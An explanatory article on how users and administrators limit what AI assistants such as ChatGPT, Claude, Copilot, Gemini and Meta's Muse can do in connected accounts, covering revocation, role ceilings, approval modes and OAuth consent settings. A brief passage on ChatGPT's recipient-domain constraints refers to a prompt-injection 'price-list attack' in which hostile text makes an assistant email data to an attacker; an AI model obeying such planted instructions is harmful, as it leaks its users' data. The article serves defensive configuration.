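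Muse, Meta's personal agent, requests similarly broad access. AInauten's *Meta wants its new AI agent to run your digital life*, a short item from a news aggregator, reports that Muse can use people's email, payment information and online accounts to complete tasks autonomously. The item suggests starting with a separate account, a hard spending cap and approval before every payment.

People can take two of those precautions without relying on Meta. They can open a separate email account for the agent, and some banks issue cards with a spending limit. If Muse reaches an account through OAuth, the account's owner can also revoke that access through the connected service, regardless of which controls Meta offers.

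### Changing a permission, disconnecting and revoking

People who want an assistant out of their account can take three different steps, and the mildest of them leaves the assistant connected.

| Step | What it stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change the permission in the assistant | Some or all actions without a prompt | The connection, the OAuth grant and its tokens |
| Disconnect the account in the assistant | The assistant's future use of that account | The grant in the service's own records |
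| Revoke the grant at the service | Access under that grant, including new tokens | Data the assistant already has, and any separate browser sign-in |

Someone who still wants the assistant's help but with more prompts can change a permission, for example by moving Gmail from "Allow low-risk actions" to "Always ask" in ChatGPT.

To disconnect an app in ChatGPT, the user opens Settings, selects Apps or Plugins, chooses the app and disconnects the account. In Claude, the list of apps is under Customize > Connectors. OpenAI says disconnecting stops future access through that account, and that the provider may have its own controls for unlinking it. An assistant's maker can use the OAuth revocation standard to tell the service to revoke the tokens at the same time, but the user can't confirm from the assistant's menu that this has happened.

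The service's own list of connected apps is a better place to check. *Connected Apps*, a help page from the music-marketing service Dynamoi, describes a typical list. It can show each app's name, when the user granted access and whether the app is still authorized, with a button to disconnect the app where access can be revoked. Google has a similar page in its account settings. If the assistant still appears there after the user has disconnected it, the user can remove it.

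Revoking access is also the right step if a token may have been stolen, since the assistant's settings don't stop a thief from using it. For everyday use, it makes sense to disconnect in the assistant first and then revoke access at the service. Someone who only revokes access will probably see the connector fail, and might then reconnect it when prompted without remembering why it stopped working.

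When a connector's server holds its own grant to the service behind it, as with Notion, disconnecting the assistant from the server may leave that grant in place, and the user has to look for it in Notion. Anthropic also lets people add custom connectors that send a fixed credential, such as an API key, with every request instead of relying on an OAuth grant. Removing such a connector stops Claude from using the key, but anyone else with a copy can keep using it until its owner cancels it at the service.

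Pausing a dot stops its work, and disconnecting 1Password removes its access to the saved logins, but the dot may stay signed in to websites after either step. To sign it out, according to Xcelcor, the user opens Settings > Cloud browser > Cookies and clears the data for one site or all of them.

None of these steps erases what an assistant has already read. OpenAI keeps app permissions separate from the controls for memory, data retention and model training, so a person who disconnects a mailbox has to manage old chats and memories separately. With dots, this is currently only partly possible. Users can't view or delete a dot's individual memories, according to Xcelcor, and turning off ChatGPT's memory stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing new information but leaves the dot with what it already has.

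## How do Claude and ChatGPT combine administrators' and members' settings?

On a company plan, members can choose only from the settings their administrators allow. For each tool in Claude, the administrators' settings determine the most permissive setting available to a member, who can choose that or a stricter one. ChatGPT has separate controls for who can use an app, what the app can do and when ChatGPT asks first, and it gives members fewer choices. In both products, a member with several roles gets whatever the most permissive role allows, so a restriction in one role often has no effect.

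### Claude's three gates

A member can use a connector in Claude once three conditions are met. First, an Owner or Primary Owner, the two highest roles in a Claude organization, must add the connector. Until then, nobody in the company sees it. Second, at least one of the member's roles must include the connector, so a marketing team may have Gmail in Claude while the payments team doesn't. Third, the member must connect their own account. According to Anthropic, administrators can't do this for them unless the company's identity provider approves connections centrally.

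Only Enterprise plans let a company vary access by role. According to its *Release notes* (2026), Anthropic introduced custom roles on 9 April for features such as Cowork and extended them to connectors and individual tools on 28 May. On a Team plan, an Owner can set a policy for each tool, but it applies to everyone.

Administrators assign custom roles to groups, such as departments, and members get the roles of every group they belong to. Someone who works across two departments can therefore have two roles with conflicting settings for the same tool.

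### How Claude works out the ceiling

Administrators set each tool to one of three levels. Blocked prevents Claude from seeing or calling the tool. Needs approval lets Claude use the tool, but the member has to confirm each call. Always allow lets the member turn off the confirmations. Members then choose their own setting from Always allow, Ask and Never.

When the levels disagree, Anthropic says, Claude first takes the loosest level that any of the member's roles grants. It then compares that level with the organization's policy for the tool and keeps the stricter of the two. If Blocked counts as 0, Needs approval as 1 and Always allow as 2, the rule is:

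ceiling = min(organization's policy, max(grants in the member's roles))

A ceiling of 2 lets members choose any setting for a tool. A ceiling of 1 removes Always allow from their options, and a ceiling of 0 makes the tool unavailable. Members can always choose a stricter setting than their company requires, such as Never for a tool that their colleagues use without confirmation.

Roles can have different permissions for individual tools within a connector. Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* gives the example of Jira, a program for tracking tasks, with its `search_issues` tool set to Needs approval and every other tool set to Blocked. Members with that role can only search Jira through Claude. If they ask Claude to create a ticket, it replies that it has no tool for that.

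Anthropic enforces administrators' limits on its own servers, so they apply on the web, on phones and in the desktop app, but not to connectors that members run on their own computers. If Claude temporarily can't load the permissions, it denies access. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a tool runs without an approval prompt only if the organization's separate Claude Code settings also allow it.

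### When one role blocks sending and another allows it

Suppose a company's email connector has a tool called `send_email`, and the organization's policy for it is Always allow. The Support role blocks the tool and the Sales role always allows it. An employee who helps both teams has both roles.

| Organization's policy | Support role | Sales role | Ceiling | What the employee can choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
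| Always allow | Blocked | Always allow | Always allow | Always allow, Ask or Never |
| Always allow | Blocked | The employee doesn't have it | Blocked | Nothing |
| Always allow | Blocked | Needs approval | Needs approval | Ask or Never |
| Needs approval | Blocked | Always allow | Needs approval | Ask or Never |
| Blocked | Blocked | Always allow | Blocked | Nothing |

In the first row, the Support role's block has no effect on this employee. The looser of the two grants is Always allow and the organization's policy is also Always allow, so the employee can let Claude send email without asking. The block works only on people who have the Support role and no other role that grants the tool.

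Changing the organization's policy to Needs approval lowers the ceiling for everyone (fourth row), including sales staff who send dozens of routine messages a day. The company could instead set the Sales role to Needs approval, which would not affect other departments but would still interrupt the whole sales team. To restrict only this employee, an administrator would have to remove them from the Sales group and give them a role with the same permissions as Sales except sending.

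In a role, unlike in the organization's policy, "blocked" therefore means only that this role doesn't grant the tool. Another role can still grant it. This suits Anthropic's recommendation to give everyone a basic role and add others on top. If the strictest role applied instead, a basic role that blocked sending would override any added role that allowed it.

The same rule makes exceptions awkward. A company can't stop trainees from sending by adding a Trainee role that blocks it, because their basic role may already allow it. It has to leave sending out of the basic role and grant it only to the people who need it. Roles that existed before Anthropic added connector permissions may also still allow sending, because they started with every connector on Always allow.

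When an administrator sets a connector's level in one role, Claude warns of conflicts by listing any other roles that grant it at a different level. "View effective role" shows the combined access a member's roles provide and which role grants each item. As an exception to the rule, if any of a member's roles restricts Claude's mobile apps, that restriction applies whatever the other roles allow.

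### Members whom custom roles don't bind

Custom roles apply only to people whose membership type is "Custom". Members with the built-in types User, Admin and Owner can use every connector the organization has enabled, subject only to the organization's policy for each tool. If an administrator adds a User to the Support group without changing their type to "Custom", that person can still send email through Claude.

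A sync can also change the type back. Some companies copy their staff list from an identity provider and use its groups to set each person's type in Claude. If an administrator sets someone to "Custom" by hand and the company later turns on this mapping, the next full sync returns that person to the type their group maps to. If that type is User, the role's limits on connectors stop applying, even though nobody has edited the role.

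Mistakes that remove access are easier to notice than mistakes that grant it. People whose type is "Custom" but who belong to no group with a role lose access to all the features that roles control. They will probably complain the same day, whereas someone who is mistakenly allowed to send email has less reason to report it.

Owners can't reliably check these settings with their own accounts, because custom roles don't limit what Owners see. Anthropic warns that an Owner or Admin who tests a connector may get a different result from the members it is meant for. Testing with an ordinary member's account is more reliable, but role changes can take up to 15 minutes to reach that account.

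### The extra check on write tools in Cowork

Cowork has one more setting for tools that change data, called Allow "Always allow" for connector tools, which is off by default. While it is off, members have to approve these tools in each task, even if the organization's policy and all their roles are set to Always allow. Anthropic says Cowork also ignores any "Always allow" choices that members saved earlier for these tools.

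Read-only tools are exempt only if the connector's developer has labeled them read-only. Most custom connectors have no such labels, so Cowork treats all their tools as if they could change something. An employee who only searches a company's in-house customer database may see the same approval prompt as one who edits it.

Anthropic describes this check in two ways. Its help pages say that members approve the tools once per task, while its course for administrators says that members confirm each write. A task that sends fifty emails would therefore need one approval under the first description and fifty under the second.

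Cowork's modes complicate things further. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains how each mode treats a tool:

| The tool's permission | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, with a check or a prompt first if its connector marks it as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the member | Runs, unless an automated check considers it risky | Runs |
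| Always ask | Asks the member | Asks the member | Asks the member |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

Setting `send_email` to "Needs approval" does not guarantee that a person reviews every message, though an administrator might reasonably expect it to. In Auto mode, an automated check may be the only review, and in Skip mode there is none. The extra setting for write tools may not prevent this. If it only stops "Always allow" from applying, a write tool would be treated as "Needs approval" and could still run in Auto mode without a person's approval.

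Owners can make Auto mode unavailable to their members. "Always ask" would also help, but each member decides whether to use it, and not every company account has it yet. It also covers only the chosen tool, so Claude may reach the same information through another one. Blocked is the safe setting for a company that can't accept a single unapproved email, because it works the same way in all three modes.

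### Who can use an app in ChatGPT

OpenAI keeps role access, actions and permissions separate. A member can send email only if their role includes the app and the sending action is on. The permission setting then determines whether they see a prompt.

Role access is available on Enterprise and Edu plans. On a Business plan, an administrator can turn an app on or off for the whole workspace (OpenAI's word for a company's shared account) but can't limit it to certain teams. A small company that wants only its finance staff to connect an accounting app would need a different plan or have to rely on the accounting service to block everyone else.

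Custom roles in ChatGPT combine much as they do in Claude. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* lists three states for most permissions: On, Off and Default, which uses the workspace's setting. A member has a permission if any of their roles grants it, even if another role sets it to Off.

Default can also grant access. Suppose the workspace allows web search, and an administrator turns it off in a role for contractors. A contractor who also has a role for an unrelated project can still search the web if that role leaves web search on Default. To prevent this, the administrator would have to choose Off in every role the contractor holds.

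In ChatGPT, roles can override the workspace's setting for a feature. A member whose roles are all set to Off doesn't get the feature, even if the workspace has it on. A role set to On grants the feature even if the workspace has it off, within what the plan allows. Claude's organization-wide switch is stricter, because no role can turn on a feature that the organization has turned off. ChatGPT is closer to Claude on connected apps, because an app has to be on in the workspace before a role can include it.

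OpenAI does have one kind of role that takes access away. Lockdown Mode restricts features that use the network, including some apps, even if a member's other roles grant them. Because it is a package of security restrictions, it isn't a convenient way to stop one person from using one app.

### What an app can do, including later

Under Actions, an administrator can allow an app's read actions, its write actions or, in many cases, individual actions. In the email example, the employee with both roles would get the email app in ChatGPT if either role included it. If an administrator turned off the sending action, the employee couldn't send email through the app under either role.

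Apps can gain actions after an administrator has reviewed them, so ChatGPT has a separate setting called New actions. It can turn on all new actions, only new read actions or none. If an email app could only search at first and later gained the ability to send, as Claude's Gmail connector did, the read-only option would keep sending off until an administrator allowed it. Choosing "Disable new actions" doesn't turn off actions that are already on.

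The quick way to set up an app in ChatGPT can turn on actions that don't exist yet. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) explains that when an administrator selects both read and write actions, ChatGPT also selects the option to turn on all future actions. Selecting only read actions does the same for future read actions. An administrator who is happy with the current list should therefore still check New actions before leaving the page.

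Claude has a similar rule for new connectors. Each role has a row for all connectors, and a level chosen there also applies to any connector the company adds later. If the row is set to "Custom", a new connector stays blocked for that role until an administrator sets a level. "Custom" is better for a company that wants to review each connector first, though it creates more work.

### Recipients, shared drives and sites

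According to the whitepaper, Enterprise administrators can use OpenAI's parameter constraints to limit who receives what ChatGPT sends. They can make the sending action accept only addresses at an approved domain, and can do the same for `share_file` in Google Drive. For GitHub, where programmers store code, they can limit an action to the company's own repositories.

A rule like this could stop the price-list attack described earlier. If the attacker's address is outside the approved domains, ChatGPT can't send the message, even if the employee clicks "Allow" without reading the prompt. The model also receives the rule in advance, so it can explain the problem when someone makes a legitimate request that breaks it.

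Constraints take work to maintain, because an employee can email a contract to a client only if the client's domain is on the list of allowed domains. A company with hundreds of clients may decide to leave the field unrestricted. A domain rule also doesn't prevent an employee from emailing the wrong person at the right company or attaching the wrong file.

In some Enterprise workspaces, administrators can also limit which content an app reads. In Google Drive, they can allow or block whole shared drives, but not single folders or files. In SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company files, they can choose which sites the app can read and exclude documents with certain sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential". In Outlook, they can exclude labeled messages, but ChatGPT doesn't separately check the labels on attached files.

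An empty list blocks all access in one of these settings but removes the restriction in others. If no drives are allowed, ChatGPT can't read any shared drive. If no teams are listed for Microsoft Teams, the restriction on teams no longer applies. A third setting, Manage domains, limits which accounts members can connect, for example to those ending in `@acme.com`. If its list is empty, members can connect accounts from any domain. OpenAI recommends testing one item that should work and one that shouldn't after each change.

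### Why company members can't save "Always allow" in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's permission setting has the same four levels for companies as for personal accounts. An administrator chooses one for the workspace and can choose a different one for a particular app. The usual workspace-wide menu leaves out "Allow all actions", but the menu for some individual apps includes it.

Under "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT can make some changes without asking, so a company that wants a prompt before every change should choose "Allow read actions" or "Always ask". The whitepaper says in one place that ChatGPT requires confirmation before writing to an outside service, but in another that administrators can have it ask only before important or sensitive actions. OpenAI's newer help pages support the second statement.

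When ChatGPT asks for approval, a member of a company workspace can approve or refuse the action, but OpenAI doesn't offer them a lasting "Always allow" option. This is probably because the company's policy is supposed to determine when ChatGPT asks. If members could save a permanent approval, someone in a hurry could override that policy with one click.

In Claude, a company can let the assistant use connected apps without asking first, but each member decides whether to accept this, so a careful employee can keep the approval prompts even if everyone else has turned them off. In ChatGPT, the administrator decides for everybody. A member who wants more prompts may have no setting for them, though they can still disconnect their account.

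ChatGPT's approach makes it easier for a company to know which prompts its staff see, while Claude's gives staff more freedom to choose settings that suit their work. For example, a salesperson who sends only meeting confirmations and one who sends price offers could reasonably want different settings for the same tool. Some of ChatGPT's prompts also come from workspace agents, which colleagues can share and whose builders choose the actions and approvals.

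### Who can change the settings

Claude and ChatGPT both have a built-in role called Admin, but its powers differ. Anthropic lets Claude's Admins invite and remove ordinary members but reserves enabling connectors for Owners. OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists managing apps among the powers of both Admins and Owners. Organizations on Claude's Enterprise plans can also delegate parts of an Owner's job through custom roles.

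| Setting | Who can change it in Claude | Who can change it in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Which connectors or apps the company has | Owners; custom roles that can manage "Libraries" | Owners and Admins |
| Which tools or actions are on for everyone | Owners; probably also custom roles that can manage "Libraries" | Owners and Admins |
| What a custom role includes | Owners; custom roles that can manage "Identity & Access" | Owners; in some cases Admins and group managers |
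| Who gets a custom role | Owners; custom roles that can manage "Identity & Access" | Owners |
| Company-wide approval settings | Owners, for Cowork's check on write tools | Owners, who alone manage workspace settings |

In Claude, anyone who can manage Identity & Access can widen their own access by editing the role they hold. If that role blocks `send_email`, they can change that setting to Always allow. The organization's policy would still limit them, but they can also turn on Owner access, a beta feature that gives a role all of an Owner's administrative powers. Anthropic advises companies to give this permission only to trusted security and IT staff.

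Anthropic says no other permission in a custom role lets people increase their own access, but a person who can manage Libraries can also manage the Connectors page, where the organization sets its policy for each tool. If their role sets a tool to Always allow and the organization's policy is stricter, loosening the policy would raise the limit on their own access, along with everyone else's. A company should probably be as careful with the Libraries permission as with the other one.

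In ChatGPT, groups are a less obvious way for members' access to change. OpenAI's *Managing groups and group managers in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a group manager as a member who can do certain administrative tasks for one group. On Enterprise plans, an Owner can let group managers edit the roles assigned to their group. Because group managers belong to the group, changing its roles can also widen their own access.

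If several groups share a role, a manager who edits it changes access for all of them. Because a member needs only one role with a setting on, the edit can also undo a restriction set elsewhere. OpenAI recommends separate roles for groups that need separate settings. ChatGPT's Admins can't assign roles, but they can manage groups, so an Admin could presumably join a group whose role already allows more access.

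### Which product cuts more finely?

Claude is better than ChatGPT at giving different people different tools in the same connector. With one connector and three roles, a company can let Sales send email, make Marketing confirm each message and allow Support only to search. According to OpenAI's instructions, ChatGPT administrators set actions for the whole app and use roles to choose who gets it. The whitepaper mentions role-based control over read and write actions on Enterprise and Edu plans, but OpenAI's newer help pages explain role-based control only for whole apps.

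ChatGPT is better at limiting what happens within a single action. Claude's three levels apply to a whole tool, so a salesperson with permission to send can write to anyone. In ChatGPT, a parameter constraint can restrict recipients to a list of approved domains. If a company's main worry is that a malicious instruction will make the assistant send data out, this constraint is probably more useful than Claude's finer roles, as long as the list is short enough to maintain.

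### Can members see who restricted them?

Neither product fully shows members what is blocked. In Claude, a blocked connector disappears from the member's menu, so they may not know the company has it. If only some of a connector's tools are blocked, the member sees those in gray with the message "This tool is not enabled for your role. Contact your administrator."

The message is the same when the organization's policy, rather than the member's role, blocks the tool. Claude is clearer about its built-in features. It tells members when the organization has turned one off, and it tells them to ask for access when their role doesn't include it.

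ChatGPT keeps a restricted plugin in its directory and labels it "Disabled by admin". Employees can therefore see that the plugin exists and is blocked, but the label doesn't show whether the cause is the workspace's setting, their role or an app inside the plugin.

To find the cause of the complaint, a Claude administrator can use "View effective role" to see what the member's roles grant and compare that with the organization's policy. For ChatGPT, OpenAI suggests checking the app, the member's roles, the actions, the permission setting, the connected account and any limits on content. It also warns administrators not to turn on unwanted actions or widen permissions in the connected service just to make a missing control appear.

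## Who sets the limits in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google Gemini?

Administrators set most of the limits, and they do so in two separate places. This is because Microsoft and Google each run an assistant and also store the mail, calendars and files that other companies' assistants can connect to. If a business keeps its mail with Google, its Google administrator can stop Claude, ChatGPT or Copilot from reading that mail, whatever the settings in those products.

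| | Settings for its own assistant | Settings for outside assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 admin center; managing connectors takes a Global or Search Administrator | Entra ID; changing the rules on user consent takes a Privileged Role Administrator or, in the web console, a Global Administrator |
| Google | Admin console, under "Gemini app"; takes the Gemini Settings privilege | Admin console, under "API controls"; takes the Service Settings privilege |

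In a large company, the person who lets Copilot edit tickets in Jira may have no say in whether ChatGPT can read Outlook. Blocking every outside assistant in Google's API controls does not disconnect Gemini from Gmail, because Gemini has its own setting.

Google shows administrators the OAuth scopes that each outside app requests, but it doesn't show them the scopes of its own apps, and some of those scopes are internal to Google.

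### Copilot's federated connectors

Copilot has two kinds of connector. With a synced connector, an administrator connects a service for the whole organization, and Microsoft copies its data into an index. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* explains that a federated connector fetches data live through MCP instead of copying it into the index, using the identity and permissions of the employee who asked. Each employee therefore has to sign in to the outside service personally.

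Federated connectors could only read data until this autumn. In May, *Federated Copilot connectors* (RohitBhatia, 2026) gave the example of asking Copilot which of next week's Google Calendar events overlap. On 9 November, Microsoft announced in *Turn Copilot insights into action with connector write capabilities* (2026) that the connectors could also create, update and delete data. Copilot can now, for example, turn a meeting transcript into Jira tickets or change the status of a Notion page.

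This works in Copilot Chat and in Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer tasks. Copilot's Researcher agent is still read-only. By December the list of connectors had grown to several hundred services, including Gmail, Slack and QuickBooks, according to Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026). Some of these connectors are also read-only.

Some employees may have granted Copilot write access before it had tools that used it. In August, pclark (2026), a user of the shared-inbox program Front, reported that the consent screen listed both read and write access but Copilot offered only tools for reading. Under such a grant, Copilot could gain a tool for sending messages without the user seeing another consent screen, and the user would first learn of the change from the approval prompt.

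### What can an administrator turn on, and for whom?

The Microsoft 365 admin center has four layers of control over federated connectors. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data* lists them from the broadest to the narrowest:

| Setting | What an administrator can limit with it |
|---|---|
| Agent and plugin access | All connectors from one type of publisher |
| User access | The people who can use any agent or plugin |
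| Your connections | One connector, for everyone or for chosen people and groups |
| Tools | One connector or one tool |

Every layer must allow an employee access, and the employee also needs a Copilot license. To give only the finance team the QuickBooks connector, an administrator can enable it under "Your connections" and use "Add staging" to choose the finance group. Microsoft designed staging for gradual rollouts, but a company can apparently leave it in place.

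The broadest layer began as an agent setting called "Allowed agent types". It lets an administrator separately allow or disallow agents built by Microsoft, by the customer's own organization and by external publishers. Microsoft extended the setting to connectors on 5 October, according to itelio's *Manage Copilot connectors (Global setting) from Agent 365*. Recent guides place the checkboxes for these three types under "Agent and plugin access".

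Asböck explains in *Retirement of the Set-FederatedConnectorToggle PowerShell cmdlet* that the setting replaced a command that turned off all federated connectors at once. A company that had used the command had until 20 October to recreate its block in the new setting, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft moves Copilot connector controls before October deadline*.

Clearing the checkbox for external publishers blocks their current connectors and any they release later. An administrator can still turn on individual connectors as exceptions, so a cautious company could clear the box and then add the few it needs. But the same checkbox also covers external publishers' agents and plugins, which staff may already rely on.

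The types refer to who built the connector, which isn't always the company that runs the connected service. In April, Microsoft's list of its own connectors included Google Calendar, HubSpot and Notion. If an administrator clears "external publishers" to keep Copilot inside Microsoft's products, Copilot may therefore still be able to reach a Google calendar.

Microsoft also has an AI Administrator role, but in early 2026, Topedia's *Federated Copilot Connectors will reach General Availability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reported that people with this role couldn't update federated connectors in the admin center. Microsoft describes a way to delegate connector management to AI Administrators through Entra roles and consent policies, but doesn't distinguish federated connectors from synced ones. Its instructions for federated connectors still name only Global and Search Administrators,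 so a company should test the delegation before relying on it.

When a company builds its own federated connector, its administrator can choose the connector's OAuth scopes, which isn't possible with ready-made connectors. According to Microsoft's *Set up custom federated connectors*, the administrator registers the connector with the outside service and enters the scopes. For an in-house customer database, the administrator could enter only a read scope. Copilot's token then couldn't be used to change records, even if someone later added an editing tool to the server.

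### Can an administrator allow reading but not writing?

Copilot has no single switch for tools that write or delete. They come with the connector, and Microsoft doesn't let administrators enable them separately. KBY Technologies concludes that the only protections are the user's approval and the permissions in the other service. That seems slightly too strong, because its own list includes blocking individual tools under Agents > Tools. An administrator may be able to block `create_issue` in one connector and `delete_page` in another, but has to find each tool first.

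Administrators can't always easily find the tools that can change or delete data. Microsoft has announced a view that labels each connector's tools Read, Write or Delete, but it still lists the view as "Coming soon" in its documentation and warns that some connectors won't have it. The list of tools also depends on the account the administrator uses to sign in to the service. An administrator with a view-only account could see a short list that leaves out the delete tools available to colleagues with more access.

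The list can also change after the review. itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors* reproduces a Microsoft notice that connectors will get their tools from the MCP server when they are used. Publishers can then add a tool without resubmitting the connector. Microsoft screens new tools automatically, but administrators can't turn off these updates separately. They can only disable the connector or limit it to certain people. Microsoft seems to have no equivalent of ChatGPT's New actions setting, which can hold back new write actions until an administrator allows them.

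In *Copilot Cowork Governance*, Heil (2026) considers the employee's own permissions in the outside service the most important control on writing to it. But a view-only account in Jira, for example, also prevents the employee from editing tickets by hand.

### Who decides whether Copilot asks first?

Each employee sets the limits on how Copilot uses connector tools. Tools that only read start on "Always allow". Tools that write or delete start on "Needs approval", so before Copilot uses one, it shows the employee the tool, the connector and the details it is about to send. The employee can allow the action once, allow the tool for the rest of the conversation, always allow it, or cancel. "Always allow" lasts until the employee changes it or the publisher changes the tool.

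Xcelcor points out that Microsoft promises explicit confirmation of each action in its release note, but its documentation shows that users can turn confirmation off. Heil found no documented setting that lets a Copilot administrator require approval or remove "Always allow". A company that wants a person to check every deletion in Copilot therefore has to trust its staff to keep the confirmation prompt on, or block the tool. In Claude, an administrator can require approval by setting a tool's ceiling to "Needs approval".

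Copilot Cowork is stricter with Microsoft's own services. Heil writes that if an employee tells it to stop asking before it sends Outlook mail or posts in Teams, the choice lasts only for that conversation. The same choice for a Jira tool carries over to the next conversation. A scheduled task that runs while the employee is away normally asks before it changes a shared system, but it may go ahead if the employee approved the action during setup, or has both chosen "Always allow" for the tool and saved a login.

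Cowork also supports plugins, which can bundle connectors with written instructions for particular kinds of work. According to Microsoft's *Manage plugins for Copilot Cowork*, an administrator can install a plugin for chosen groups, limit who sees it or block it for everyone. Employees can't remove a plugin an administrator installed for them, but they can turn it off in their own conversations.

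Employees can also upload plugins and share them with particular colleagues. They need an administrator's approval only to publish a plugin to the whole organization. Heil reports that no single setting turns this sharing off. If an administrator later blocks a plugin, conversations already under way keep using it until they end.

### Gemini's switch for Google apps

Gemini's main control is much coarser. An administrator can select "Allow access to Workspace apps", which covers Calendar, Docs, Drive, Gmail, Keep and Tasks together. A separate switch covers other Google apps, such as Maps and YouTube. Administrators can set each switch differently for particular departments (which Google calls organizational units) or groups, and a group's setting overrides the department's.

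Administrators have a switch that lets Gemini fetch content from Workspace, but it works only if the company has Google's smart features on and employees keep their Gemini conversation history. Employees can then decide whether to let Gemini use their content. If an administrator later turns the switch off, employees keep their old chats, but Gemini can't fetch anything more from Workspace.

Google describes one way to remove a single app from the bundle, which is to disable the service itself. If a department doesn't have Tasks, Gemini can't use Tasks there. But if someone in that department asks Gemini to create a calendar event and add a reminder, Gemini does neither. The method is impractical for Gmail because the department would lose its email.

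Gemini connects to other companies' services, such as Asana, Mailchimp and Salesforce, through Google Workspace Marketplace, Google's store for add-on software. Google's *Support access to Workspace Integrations* explains that an administrator who manages the store with an allowlist can use the same list to determine who gets each integration. The API controls described below don't restrict these integrations.

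Some integrations also need a helper app in the outside service. For example, if a company keeps an allowlist in Asana, it has to add the helper app there as well. Both lists apply to a whole integration. Google's instructions don't describe a way for an administrator to let Gemini read Asana tasks but not edit them, so a company that wants this limit would have to set it through permissions in Asana.

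### Entra's rules for outside assistants

When ChatGPT or Claude asks for a Microsoft account's mail or calendar, the request goes through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider. The administrator's main decision there is which permissions employees may grant without help. Microsoft offers three standard choices. Suppose that the administrator has classified reading calendars as a "low-impact" permission but not reading mail:

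| User-consent setting | The assistant asks to read calendars | The assistant asks to read calendars and mail |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't consent | An administrator has to approve | An administrator has to approve |
| Verified publishers, low-impact permissions only | The employee can accept if Microsoft has verified the publisher | An administrator has to approve |
| Any app, except for permissions reserved to administrators | The employee can accept | The employee can accept |

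The middle choice also covers apps that the company has registered itself. Microsoft recommends limiting user consent to verified publishers because attackers sometimes create apps solely to trick people into granting access. Verification shows who publishes an app, but not whether the app needs all the permissions it requests.

Companies can also write their own consent policies, which specify what permissions users may grant and under what conditions. The user-consent settings apply to everyone in the organization, so they are a poor way to give an assistant to a single team. An administrator can do that by requiring people to be assigned to the app before they use it. Employees then can't consent for themselves, so an administrator has to consent for them.

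An employee who can't accept a request has no way forward unless the company has turned on the admin-consent workflow. With the workflow on, the employee can send the request to an administrator for review. The reviewer should read the permissions closely, because approving the request normally makes the app available to the whole organization, not only to the person who asked. (OpenAI's ChatGPT is among the apps for which companies give consent this way.)

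Stricter consent settings affect only later requests. If forty employees let an assistant read their mail last spring and the company turns off user consent today, the assistant can still read those forty mailboxes. An administrator has to find and revoke the old grants separately.

### Google's four access levels

In Google's API controls, an administrator finds the assistant by its name or OAuth client ID and gives it one of four access levels. The administrator can set different levels for different departments.

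| Level | What the assistant can reach |
|---|---|
| Trusted | Every Google service, including restricted ones |
| Limited | Unrestricted services only |
| Specific Google data | Only the scopes that the administrator has listed |
| Blocked | Nothing |

The administrator also marks each service, such as Gmail or Calendar, as restricted or unrestricted. If Gmail is restricted and Calendar is not, an assistant with Limited access can request calendar data but not mail. An assistant at the "Specific Google data" level can use a scope even for a restricted service, if the administrator has listed that scope.

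Restricting a service immediately affects apps that people already use. Google says that previously installed apps the administrator hasn't trusted stop working, and that it revokes their tokens. This makes the setting more effective than Entra's for withdrawing access, but an administrator who restricts Gmail because of one assistant might also cut off a scheduling program that the sales team uses all day.

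For Gmail, Drive and Chat, the administrator can choose a milder restriction that still lets employees grant untrusted apps any scope not on Google's high-risk list. In Drive, employees can still grant `drive.file`, the scope for selected files.

The list includes nine of the fourteen Gmail scopes, among them `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.metadata`, which doesn't expose the text of messages. The other five cover only labels and add-ons. Because the list covers both reading a mailbox and permanently deleting its contents, an administrator can't use it to allow one and prevent the other, but can do so with "Specific Google data".

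Many assistants will be new to the company and have no access level yet. An administrator can let employees use all of these unconfigured apps, those that request only basic sign-in details, or none. Even if all are allowed, they can reach only unrestricted data. If the administrator allows requests, employees can ask for a blocked unconfigured app, and the decision applies to everyone in their organizational unit.

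The request process doesn't cover apps that already have a level. If an administrator has limited an assistant to calendars and an employee tries to connect mail, Google blocks the attempt without offering a way to request more access. The employee has to contact the administrator directly.

### A company that wants calendars read but not mail

Suppose a company wants an outside assistant to find free times for meetings. It should read employees' calendars but never their mail. The settings depend on where the calendars are and which assistant the company uses:

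| System | Setting | The limit falls on |
|---|---|---|
| Google, for ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot | "Specific Google data", with the sign-in scopes and `calendar.readonly` | Scopes, for one app |
| Entra, for ChatGPT or Claude | An administrator approves `Calendars.Read` but not `Mail.Read`, and employees can't add permissions themselves | Scopes, for one app |
| ChatGPT | Calendar app on with read actions only; mail app off | App and action |
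| Claude | Calendar connector on with its writing tools blocked; mail connector off | Connector and tool |
| Copilot, for Google calendars | Google Calendar connector on; Gmail connector off | Connector |
| Gemini | No separate setting; the switch covers both | All Workspace apps |

If Google hosts the calendars, I would start with Google's setting, because it still applies if someone later turns on the mail app in ChatGPT by mistake. The list has to include the sign-in scopes, or employees can't sign in to the assistant with their Google accounts. "Limited" would also keep the assistant out of mail if Gmail were restricted, but it would leave the assistant able to reach Drive and every other unrestricted service.

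The plan can fail if the assistant requests a scope that the company hasn't listed, because Google would refuse it. For example, a calendar connector that can create events may request a scope for editing as well as reading. ChatGPT requests the Google scopes that its enabled actions need, so turning off the writing actions first should narrow the request. If a connector always requests the editing scope, the company has to list that scope to use the connector, and block the writing tools in the assistant. Google's limit would still protect mail, but only the assistant's own software would prevent changes to the calendar.

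In Entra, the quickest method is to classify `Calendars.Read` as low-impact and let employees consent to it. Employees then can't grant access to their mail, but they can give any other app from a verified publisher access to their calendars. If only one assistant should have access, an administrator has to approve that assistant and turn off user consent, or write a custom policy. The company also needs to look for older grants that cover mail.

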